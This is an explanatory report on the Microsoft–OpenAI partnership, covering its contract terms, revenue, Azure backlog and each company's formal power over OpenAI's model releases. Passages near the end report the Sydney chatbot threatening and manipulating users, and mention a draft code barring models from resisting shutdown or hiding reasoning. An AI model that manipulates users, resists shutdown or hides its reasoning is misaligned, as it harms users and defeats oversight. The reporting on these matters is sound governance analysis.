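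AGI no longer affects the payments between Microsoft and OpenAI, but it may still affect Microsoft's access to research IP. Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if the panel verified AGI before 2030. Field concludes that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI may never have to announce AGI, and Willison and Foley also think the clause is gone. The April announcement mentions neither the panel nor research IP, so the companies may have kept the research term or deleted it without saying so.

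### What each side gave and got

In the table, what one company got is mostly what the other gave up.

| Agreement | What OpenAI got | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Permission to build computing capacity outside Azure | The first chance to supply new capacity; a new Azure order of undisclosed size |
| October 2025 | Consent to restructure; free choice of computing suppliers; more freedom to work with other companies | A 27% stake; access to models until 2032, even after AGI; freedom to pursue AGI; $250 billion in Azure orders |
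| April 2026 | Freedom to sell on any cloud and license its technology to others; a cap and an end date for its payments | An end to its own payments; protection from an early AGI declaration; OpenAI's products first on Azure |

Commentators disagreed about who won in April. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50B Amazon deal* called both companies winners. David Berry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft could now pick the best models from any developer, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best" to attract cloud companies. His colleague Wes Miller thought the deal was partly an admission that neither company was clearly ahead any more.

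Microsoft could already choose other models before the April amendment, and had been offering Claude in Copilot since September 2025. The amendment changed much more for OpenAI, which until then could not sell its ordinary API through Amazon or Google. OpenAI therefore gained more freedom than Microsoft, which gained mostly money and certainty.

Outsiders can't say precisely how good a deal either company got, because the current contract is not public. CBS News reported that OpenAI's June filing for a stock market listing was confidential. A public filing would probably reveal more about the cap, the percentage and what remains of the AGI clause.

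Each company also left the talks with fewer threats it could make. OpenAI can no longer escape its payments by declaring AGI. Microsoft's strongest threats had depended on OpenAI needing its permission to restructure, buy computers elsewhere and sell through Amazon. Microsoft has now given all three permissions and can't easily withdraw them.

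## Who depends on whom financially at the end of 2026?

In the three months to September 2026, Microsoft recorded $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI, nearly as much as it had paid into OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI has become one of Microsoft's largest customers. It still seems to buy more than half of its computing from Microsoft, so a sudden break would hurt both companies, but it would hurt OpenAI much more.

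### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its total. It published the figure because US accounting rules treat OpenAI, which it partly owns, as a related party. In the following quarter, it recorded $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue and two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the year before. Bishop (2026) noted in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices.

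The annual figure covers what OpenAI buys from Microsoft, mostly computing on Azure, plus the revenue share that OpenAI pays. The quarterly figure probably covers the same things, though 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) pointed out that what it includes is unclear. Neither figure is likely to include what other companies pay Microsoft for Copilot or for OpenAI's models on Azure.

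We can only roughly estimate the split because OpenAI's sales for the quarter are not public. At the reported rate of 20%, sales of $10 billion to $15 billion would produce a revenue share of $2 billion to $3 billion, leaving $7 billion to $8 billion for Azure. Azure's total revenue for the quarter was $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), so OpenAI probably accounted for a little under a quarter of it.

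At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion. That is about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate, or less if OpenAI's spending had risen by the summer. Judging by Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its customers as a whole owed it a little over two months' revenue in March. OpenAI therefore doesn't appear to be paying unusually late.

Much less money now goes from Microsoft to OpenAI. Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of its $13 billion commitment by September 2025, according to Parameter, a financial news site, and only another $0.3 billion by June 2026. It also paid OpenAI a revenue share until April 2026, but the amount is not public.

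### The $250 billion commitment

OpenAI ordered $250 billion of Azure services in October 2025. Microsoft counts this order in its remaining performance obligation, or backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. The table shows OpenAI's share of Microsoft's commercial backlog, using totals from Microsoft's earnings releases.

| End of quarter | Total backlog | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|
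| December 2024 | $298 billion | About 10% (estimate) |
| June 2025 | $368 billion | Not published |
| September 2025 | $392 billion | Not published |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 45% |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | Not published |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | About 38% (estimate) |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | Not published |

Microsoft's managers gave the 45% figure on their January 2026 earnings call, according to *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript from the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog. OpenAI's share is therefore about $281 billion. The managers also said the other 55% had grown by 28% in a year, which implies that OpenAI's share was only about $30 billion in December 2024.

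The June 2026 estimate uses a similar calculation. On the July call, Hood said the backlog had grown 25% excluding OpenAI. If OpenAI's share was still about $30 billion in June 2025, it had reached roughly $255 billion a year later. Hood also said all the growth since March had come from customers other than frontier model companies. OpenAI's share of the backlog is therefore probably shrinking slowly, as it uses the services it ordered and other customers place new orders.

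OpenAI will have to spend much faster to use up its commitment. At $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter, it would take roughly eight to nine years to spend the $250 billion it has committed to Azure services. The companies have not published a deadline or payment schedule, but the part of Microsoft's backlog due more than a year ahead had more than doubled by June 2026. This suggests that most of OpenAI's orders fall in later years, when OpenAI expects to be much larger.

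### What if OpenAI runs short of cash?

OpenAI's commitment is firmer than many AI data centre announcements. Microsoft's managers described OpenAI's contracts as signed and lasting several years. Microsoft's backlog supports that description because it rose by $233 billion in the quarter when OpenAI made the commitment, and accounting rules don't let a company count purchases that a customer can still decline or contracts it doubts the customer will pay for.

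But OpenAI's contract to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft doesn't guarantee that it will be able to pay. If it couldn't, Microsoft could sue, stop supplying it or give it more time. Suing would damage a company that Microsoft partly owns, and cutting off its computing would reduce the revenue OpenAI needs to pay its bills. Microsoft would therefore probably agree to spread the payments over more years, at least while it thought OpenAI would recover.

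Microsoft would not be in danger if OpenAI failed to pay. The $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed it in June was small next to Microsoft's $76.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Microsoft states in its annual report that no related-party transaction is reasonably likely to have a material effect on its liquidity, or ability to pay its bills.

The larger risk is that Microsoft builds capacity for a customer who then doesn't use it. In June 2026, Microsoft had committed to $443.5 billion in lease payments, including for data centres and servers, with more than 90% due after June 2027. It would still owe this money if OpenAI cut its orders. In January, managers said that most customer contracts for AI chips covered the chips' whole useful lives. These contracts protect Microsoft if a customer doesn't renew, but not if the customer runs out of money before the contract ends.

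Hood argued in July that Microsoft could adjust if demand fell. Most of its capital spending goes on chips, which it orders fairly late, and she said it could slow those orders. It can also put off fitting out a data centre. These are good reasons to think Microsoft could limit its losses, although neither step would release it from a lease it had already signed.

### What Microsoft's stake is worth

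Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to about 25% in June 2026 because OpenAI issued new shares to other investors. The stake will probably fall again if OpenAI completes its current fundraising or lists on a stock market.

At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, a 25% stake was worth about $213 billion, nearly 18 times what Microsoft had paid and about 7% of Microsoft's market value at the time. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has since been seeking, the stake would be worth roughly $300 billion. Microsoft could not easily turn the stake into cash, since OpenAI's shares aren't listed and trying to sell a quarter of the company would probably lower the price.

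The stake's book value, the amount recorded in Microsoft's accounts, is far lower. Microsoft doesn't publish it separately, but it should be included in equity investments without a straightforward market price. That category totaled $24.6 billion in June 2026, including stakes in other companies, so the book value is at most about an eighth of the market value.

To account for its stake, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI sold everything it owned at the values in OpenAI's books and paid out the proceeds. It records the change in that amount as a gain or loss, so it records a loss when OpenAI loses money. A higher valuation of OpenAI doesn't by itself produce a gain. Microsoft may record one when other investors put money in, because there is then more to pay out, even though Microsoft owns a smaller percentage.

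The investment in OpenAI has made Microsoft's reported profit fluctuate. It reduced net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, then added about $7.6 billion in the next quarter, mostly because of OpenAI's restructuring. For that second quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion with OpenAI and $30.9 billion without it. The investment reduced net income by only $14 million in the quarter to March 2026 and added $207 million in the quarter to September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*.

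In the year to June 2026, gains on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI added $5.0 billion to Microsoft's net income of $133.7 billion. The gains were not cash that Microsoft could spend on data centres, and Microsoft also publishes a profit figure that excludes them. They are poor evidence of how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI, and Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is better evidence because OpenAI has to pay it.

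### Does 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue come from OpenAI?

In August 2026, several news sites reported that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Corden (2026) called this "rather unhealthy" in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

钛媒体's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI*, a short Chinese report, concluded that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue, and probably about 70%. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which is 65% of the $37 billion annual rate that Nadella said Microsoft's AI business had reached by the March quarter. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) also reported the $37 billion figure.

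The calculation compares the $24.1 billion Microsoft recorded over four quarters with a $37 billion figure that is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four. Microsoft did not update the AI total in July, according to 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026), so nobody outside the company could make a more consistent comparison.

Correcting for this makes OpenAI's share larger. If Microsoft's AI revenue grew by 20% every quarter, it would have been about $6.4 billion in the quarter to September 2025, $7.7 billion in the next, $9.25 billion in the March quarter and $11.1 billion in the quarter to June 2026. OpenAI's $24.1 billion would be 70% of the total, which is about $34.5 billion. At 10% growth a quarter, its share would be 68%.

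A bigger problem is that Microsoft has not explained exactly what it counts as AI revenue. OpenAI also rents ordinary processors from Microsoft, and ChatGPT uses a Microsoft service that finds information on the web. If Microsoft leaves some of these purchases, or OpenAI's revenue-share payments, out of its AI total, OpenAI's true share of that total is lower. For example, if it left out $5 billion of the $24.1 billion, the share would be about 55%.

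"More than half" is therefore a safer description than 70%, and it applies only to Microsoft's AI business. Hood said that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier model companies. Most of Microsoft's business depends little on OpenAI's payments.

Corden's headline also confuses Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's payments with its dependence on OpenAI's models. The rest of Microsoft's AI revenue includes Copilot subscriptions, which other companies pay for but which rely partly on those models. If OpenAI stopped buying from Azure, Microsoft would lose the payments but could keep selling Copilot under its licence to the models.

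### OpenAI's income and computing bill

OpenAI does not yet publish accounts. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and used up about $8 billion in cash. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion. OpenAI has promised about $710 billion to Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, more than 50 times its 2025 revenue.

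Azure accounts for about 35% of those promises but a larger share of what OpenAI spends today, because most of the other suppliers' capacity isn't ready. That larger share appears to be unpublished, but the contracts allow a rough estimate.

At the September quarter's rate, OpenAI spends about $30 billion a year on Azure. Its Oracle contract averages about $60 billion a year for perhaps 5.5 GW, or $11 billion per gigawatt, so the roughly 1 GW at Abilene would cost about $11 billion a year. The CoreWeave contracts average $4.5 billion a year, and the first Amazon contract a little over $5 billion. Abilene, CoreWeave and Amazon therefore add up to about $20 billion a year, which leaves Azure with about 60% of the combined spending.

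Azure's true share could easily be closer to half. The estimate leaves out Google, whose contract is undisclosed, and Amazon's $100 billion extension, some of which may already be running. On the other hand, OpenAI may be paying CoreWeave and Amazon less than the average in the early years. Azure's share should fall in 2027 and 2028 if Oracle and Amazon deliver on time, even if OpenAI spends more on Azure each year.

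For now, OpenAI can pay these bills only if investors keep funding it. The roughly $122 billion it raised in early 2026 would cover about four years of Azure at the current rate if it spent the money on nothing else. Some of that money came from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, so Amazon is probably helping to pay OpenAI's Azure bill.

### When a large customer has leverage

Suppose OpenAI buys a large share of Microsoft's cloud capacity, and Microsoft has borrowed money to build extra data centers for it. If OpenAI threatens to move to another provider, Microsoft still has to repay the loan, so it will probably offer a better price. But if other customers are waiting for capacity, Microsoft can sell it to them and has much less reason to give in.

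Hood said in July that customers wanted more computing than Microsoft could supply, and that when its engineers freed some capacity, Microsoft sold it within the same quarter. Demand for Azure still exceeded supply in October, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of that month's earnings call. Hood described the equipment as "pretty fungible", meaning that Microsoft can use the same machines for different models and customers.

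Microsoft may even prefer some of those customers. In October 2025, Nadella told analysts that whenever Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If OpenAI gave up chips, Microsoft could also use them for Copilot or to train its own models.

OpenAI is still too big a customer for Microsoft to replace quickly. Azure's quarterly revenue grew by about $11 billion in the year to September 2026, more than OpenAI's quarterly spending on Azure, but some of that growth came from OpenAI itself. If OpenAI left, Microsoft might need a year or more to replace the lost revenue with other customers, and it would still have to find buyers for the capacity it is building to meet the $250 billion commitment.

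How much Microsoft lost would also depend on why OpenAI left. If OpenAI moved to Oracle while demand for AI was strong, Microsoft could probably sell most of the freed computing capacity to others. If OpenAI stopped buying because investors had lost faith in AI, many of the customers waiting for capacity would be short of money too. Microsoft would then lose OpenAI's revenue when it was hardest to replace, and its stake in OpenAI would fall in value.

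Nadella seems to take this danger seriously. When an analyst asked in July about overbuilding, he said that everyone was reading about 1873, apparently meaning the financial panic that followed a boom in American railway building. He answered that Microsoft needed a good mix of customers. That quarter, OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue rose to 11%, from an average of 7% the year before.

If the relationship ended today, OpenAI would lose more than Microsoft. OpenAI would have to replace perhaps 60% of its computing while every large supplier is short of chips. Microsoft would lose about a tenth of its revenue, but could soon replace some of that with revenue from other customers. Microsoft therefore still has more bargaining power over computing, though OpenAI's position should improve as its other suppliers finish their data centres.

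Since 2023, Microsoft has come to depend less on OpenAI's models and more on OpenAI's spending. Claude and Microsoft's own models could replace much of what OpenAI's models do, but not the $10 billion a quarter in revenue from OpenAI. Microsoft now has a stronger interest in OpenAI's sales, because higher sales increase the revenue-share payments it receives until OpenAI reaches the cap, raise the value of its stake in OpenAI, and help OpenAI pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

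## What formal means does Microsoft have to influence OpenAI's releases?

Microsoft has no published right to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. It can refuse to offer the model on Azure or use it in Copilot, but since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its models through other clouds. Apart from OpenAI's own managers, a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has the clearest power to halt a release, and Microsoft doesn't choose the committee's members.

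Microsoft had more formal influence over OpenAI's releases in 2023, when the two companies had a joint safety board and OpenAI could run its models only on Azure.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them.

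The companies agreed on capability thresholds. If a new model reached one, the board had to review it before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably means adding it to a product such as Bing. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. By the time of the summit, the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

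The companies don't appear to have published the thresholds or named the board's members. It is also unclear what happened if Microsoft's members disagreed with OpenAI's. If either side could block a release, the board was the strongest formal means Microsoft ever had of stopping an unsafe launch. If the board could only give advice, OpenAI could launch despite Microsoft's objections.

The board was also supposed to check Microsoft, but Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

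There appears to be no public evidence that the board survived the October 2025 and April 2026 agreements. The companies didn't mention it when they announced the terms. They haven't announced its end either, so it may still meet. But no law required the board, and the companies could have stopped using it without telling anyone.

Diversification has made the board less useful. In 2021, OpenAI's models reached customers through OpenAI and Microsoft, so a joint review could cover both routes. OpenAI can now also sell through Amazon, which has no known role on the board. Microsoft also trains competing models, which gives OpenAI a reason to withhold test results from it before a launch. That reason is weaker than it would be with another competitor, because Microsoft's licence already gives it access to OpenAI's models.

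### Microsoft's observer seat and its shares

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and then taken him back, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board. An observer can attend meetings and read the directors' papers. The seat gave Microsoft no power to stop a risky launch, but its observer might have learned of one early enough to object. Two of OpenAI's own directors did not have that chance when ChatGPT came out.

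Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024 and does not appear to have had one since. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, and their scrutiny probably influenced the decision more than diversification did.

Microsoft still owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, now a public benefit corporation. In most companies, a shareholder that large could expect a board seat, but only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint the corporation's directors, under a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI. The Foundation can also remove directors. The word "sole" in the memorandum applies only to appointments, so other shareholders may have some say over removals, but they couldn't choose the replacement.

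Microsoft's shares allow it to sue, because Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation challenge in court how its directors balance profit against the public benefit. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to consider only the company's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. If they approved a dangerous model because OpenAI needed the revenue, Microsoft could argue that they had broken this rule. But it would need evidence of why they approved the model, and a judge would probably not decide the case until long after the launch.

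Other investors' money has reduced Microsoft's stake from 27% to 25%, but this has made little difference to its influence over releases. Microsoft can't appoint a director at either level, and its stake is still far above the 2% it needs to sue.

### Who can halt a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a launch. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of its first four members. Altman left the committee later that year. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

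The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these powers in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to restructure. Both supervise charities, and either could have challenged the plan in court. In return for Delaware's consent, OpenAI agreed to keep the committee in the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Kolter can't sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors regularly receive. He therefore has the access Microsoft once had as an observer, and his committee can act on what he learns.

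California's memorandum adds a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit must also tell California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

It is hard to tell how much the committee uses these powers. It reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. OpenAI wrote that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so the committee relies heavily on management for information. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI had taken certain precautions, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever halted or changed a release.

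Critics and supporters of the restructuring disagreed about whether the nonprofit would use its authority. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This is a fair reason for doubt, but the committee's work is confidential, so outsiders might not hear about a launch it had delayed. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, was pleased that directors would have to consider only the mission on safety questions.

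The nonprofit and the corporation also share most of their directors. The attorneys general required only two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the corporation's board. A director who has just approved a plan to launch a model may find it awkward to vote against the launch on the safety committee, even with a legal duty to put the mission first.

The committee's newest member, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, seems unlikely to approve everything. He joined the committee and the nonprofit's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over the next three years.

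The attorneys general have less direct power over individual releases. California's attorney general gets regular meetings with OpenAI's senior managers and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. If OpenAI ignored the committee's order to halt a release, the attorney general could ask a San Francisco court to enforce the memorandum. But if the committee approved a model that the attorney general thought unsafe, the memorandum would help much less, because it doesn't require the state to approve releases.

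None of these arrangements gives Microsoft a vote. Like any researcher or former employee, Microsoft can take its concerns to Kolter's committee or to the attorneys general. They would have good reason to listen, since Microsoft knows OpenAI's technology better than almost any other outsider.

### Safety wording in the agreements

OpenAI needed consent from both Microsoft and the attorneys general to restructure. The attorneys general used their position to get specific safety conditions, which they published. The terms Microsoft is known to have obtained were mostly commercial.

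According to the October 2025 announcement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now cover those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies didn't explain what the guardrails were or who would decide whether they were appropriate.

Because the phrase qualifies Microsoft's own rights, it probably limits what Microsoft can do with OpenAI's technology. For example, if OpenAI built an AGI model that could help people design weapons, it might refuse to hand the model over until Microsoft agreed to restrict who could use it. The clause would then give OpenAI influence over Microsoft's releases, but it wouldn't help Microsoft delay OpenAI's.

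The companies' other announcements are even less specific. When Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced their non-binding memorandum in September 2025, they referred only to "our shared commitment to safety". None of the five terms they published in April 2026 mentions safety.

The full contract could still contain a safety term. The guardrails may also have survived, since the licence they applied to runs until 2032. But both companies like to publicise their safety work, so they would probably have announced a new right for Microsoft to test or delay OpenAI's models.

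The April amendment also ended Azure exclusivity. This had been Microsoft's most practical means of stopping a launch, although exclusivity was never a safety term.

### What Microsoft controls in its own products

Microsoft alone decides whether to offer an OpenAI model to its own customers. In 2023, it already conducted a separate safety review after the joint board's, testing the model inside a product, where it could add further protections. It released its Bing chatbot gradually and limited how many replies a user could get in one session.

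On Azure, Microsoft runs customers' prompts and the model's answers through filters that try to detect harmful content. If someone asks for help making a bomb and the model's own training fails to prevent an answer, the filters might still block it. But they apply only when people use the model through Microsoft, so ChatGPT users get whatever protections OpenAI has chosen.

Microsoft also reviews models before adding them to Azure. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), it reviewed every flagship model that it added to the Azure OpenAI Service in 2024. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) records nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. That total does not measure how often reviewers withheld approval, and most of the reviews probably concerned ordinary product features rather than new frontier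 models.

Microsoft's strictest rules are in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025. The current version (Microsoft, 2026) covers dangerous abilities such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Microsoft first tests a model's general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does well enough to count as a frontier model, Microsoft tests it for the dangerous abilities and rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical.

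Microsoft can't release a model with a high or critical rating until it has reduced the risk to medium or low. A model counts as high-risk, for instance, if it gives someone with a science degree meaningful help in making and delivering a known biological weapon. Microsoft might then train the model to refuse such requests and test it again. It promises to pause development and release if it can't reduce the risk enough. Executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision.

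These rules mostly don't seem to apply to OpenAI's models, though they would be a strong check on them if they did. Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning the models it develops itself. It covers another company's model only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose), using more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Adapting a GPT model for office work would normally take far less than that.

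An OpenAI model that Microsoft sells unchanged therefore appears to fall under Microsoft's broader AI rules, without the framework's explicit promise to pause. Microsoft could still refuse the model, but it has not published a rule requiring it to.

Microsoft has added safety rules as it has built more of its own models. Its 2026 framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) did not. Microsoft is still working out how to test for them. In September 2026, it published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code covers only Microsoft's in-house models.

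Diversification has made it easier for Microsoft to refuse a model, because it can now offer Claude or one of its own models instead. But a refusal protects fewer people than it once could have, because customers can get OpenAI's model elsewhere.

Microsoft has asked governments for checks that would apply wherever a developer sells its models. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft's own reviews can't cover an OpenAI model sold through Amazon, but such a law would. It would bind Microsoft's other competitors too, so Microsoft also has commercial reasons to support it.

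### If Microsoft refused to host a new model

Suppose OpenAI develops a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Microsoft's testers think criminals could use it to attack hospitals, so Microsoft declines to host it on Azure until OpenAI adds stronger safeguards. OpenAI's managers and its safety committee think the existing safeguards are good enough.

The table compares the routes by which the model could reach users.

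| Route | Under the 2023 terms | Under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Azure's own model service | Microsoft keeps the model out | The same |
| OpenAI's API | Blocked, because it must run on Azure | Can run on another cloud |
| Amazon's and Google's model services | Not allowed | Allowed |
| ChatGPT | Blocked, because it must run on Azure | Can run on other suppliers' computers if they have enough capacity |

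Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards, wait for Microsoft to change its mind, or break the contract. Even breaking the contract would have meant a slow move to another cloud, so Microsoft could probably have delayed the launch by months.

Microsoft might not have had a legal right to refuse to run an OpenAI model. It had agreed to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could have argued that a refusal broke that agreement. Declining only to sell the model through the Azure OpenAI Service would have been legally safer but much less effective, because OpenAI could still have launched it in ChatGPT, using Microsoft's computers.

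If Microsoft refused to host a model on safety grounds, OpenAI could still launch it on AWS and in ChatGPT on the same day under the April 2026 terms. Axios reported that OpenAI already has a deal to offer its models on Amazon's cloud. A company that normally uses Azure could buy the model from Amazon or directly from OpenAI. Microsoft would lose those sales but would probably still earn money from them through its revenue share.

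Microsoft might invoke the rule that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support a product. In this example, Microsoft could run the model but has chosen not to, so OpenAI would have to wait for an Azure launch that Microsoft was refusing to allow. This reading would give Microsoft a veto over all of OpenAI's products. A court would probably reject it, since the companies also agreed that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud. But the argument might still cause a short delay while the lawyers discussed it.

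A shortage of computers would probably cause a longer delay. OpenAI seems to get more than half of its computing power from Azure, so it would have to make room for the new model elsewhere. It could move some older models onto Azure, or offer the new one only to paying subscribers at first. Either way, the model would reach some users soon after launch, and OpenAI could offer it to more people as Oracle and Amazon finished their data centres.

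Microsoft's refusal would have even less effect on how OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal use before public release as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring. Microsoft would have no release to refuse if OpenAI's researchers ran the model at Abilene for months without offering it to customers, as they could.

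## What has Microsoft done when the safety of a release was at stake?

There appears to be no public case of Microsoft using its leverage to make OpenAI delay a model or add safeguards. In the best-documented dispute over a launch, in early 2023, OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down, and Microsoft went ahead. When Microsoft pressed OpenAI hard in 2023 and again in 2024, it wanted access to OpenAI's people and technology.

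The table sorts the known episodes by who pressed whom.

| Episode | Who pressed whom | For what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Nobody, as far as we know | Nothing | Microsoft tested an early GPT-4, reportedly without the joint safety board's approval |
| Launch of Bing chat, February 2023 | OpenAI pressed Microsoft | A slower launch | Microsoft launched anyway |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | An OpenAI executive overrode Altman | A review by the safety board | She sent the model to the board |
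| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Microsoft pressed OpenAI's directors | Continued access to Altman and his colleagues | Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left |
| o1 model, autumn 2024 | Microsoft pressed OpenAI | Documents on how the model reasons | Unclear |
| Medicare breach, 2026 | Australia's government criticised OpenAI | Faster disclosure | No known response from Microsoft |

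### An early GPT-4 in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review such models first, had reportedly not approved the test.

Most people first heard of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times in an article that the NZ Herald republished. He said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely. His account of the missing approval is second-hand.

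Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied it, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Microsoft then changed its account. In an August 2024 letter to Altman, the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote, citing the New York Times, that Microsoft had at first denied the test "before reversing course". They also referred to Microsoft's "admission" that it had used an early GPT-4 in India before safety approval. But the letter only paraphrases Microsoft, so it is hard to tell exactly what the company admitted. It presumably accepted that the model was GPT-4, but it may or may not have accepted that it needed the board's approval and didn't have it.

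Shaw's denial could have been an honest mistake, because he may have had an older version of the chatbot in mind. Microsoft said in February 2023, as Semafor reported at the time, that it had begun testing the chatbot in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", so it had tried several versions there over about two years. But Shaw ruled out every OpenAI model, and somebody at Microsoft must have known that this was wrong.

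The test probably did little harm. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that the chatbot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen. The exchange was unpleasant but hardly dangerous, and we can't be sure which model produced the replies.

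The precedent was more worrying, because a review before release works only if both companies wait for it, and Microsoft apparently didn't. The episode also reflects poorly on OpenAI if Kokotajlo is right that its members of the safety board let the wider launch proceed after finding out that Microsoft had bypassed them. Microsoft told the UK government in 2023 that the board had reviewed GPT-4, which could be true even if the review came after the test in India.

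OpenAI's nonprofit directors took the matter more seriously. The test was one of the warning signs that led them to act against Altman a year later, according to a repost of the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

### OpenAI's warning about Sydney

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, to a limited number of users. The chatbot soon argued with users, made threats, and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife.

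That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI thought it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers, and suggested that Microsoft move more slowly.

Nadella gave a different impression in a Wired interview published at about the same time. He said Microsoft had not launched Sydney the day he first saw it, because it had to do "a lot of work to build a safety harness", in a passage quoted in an article carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre. He also suggested that Microsoft needed real users to find some of the problems, since it couldn't reproduce everything in a laboratory. The accounts can both be true, since Microsoft did some safety work before the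 launch and OpenAI thought the model needed more.

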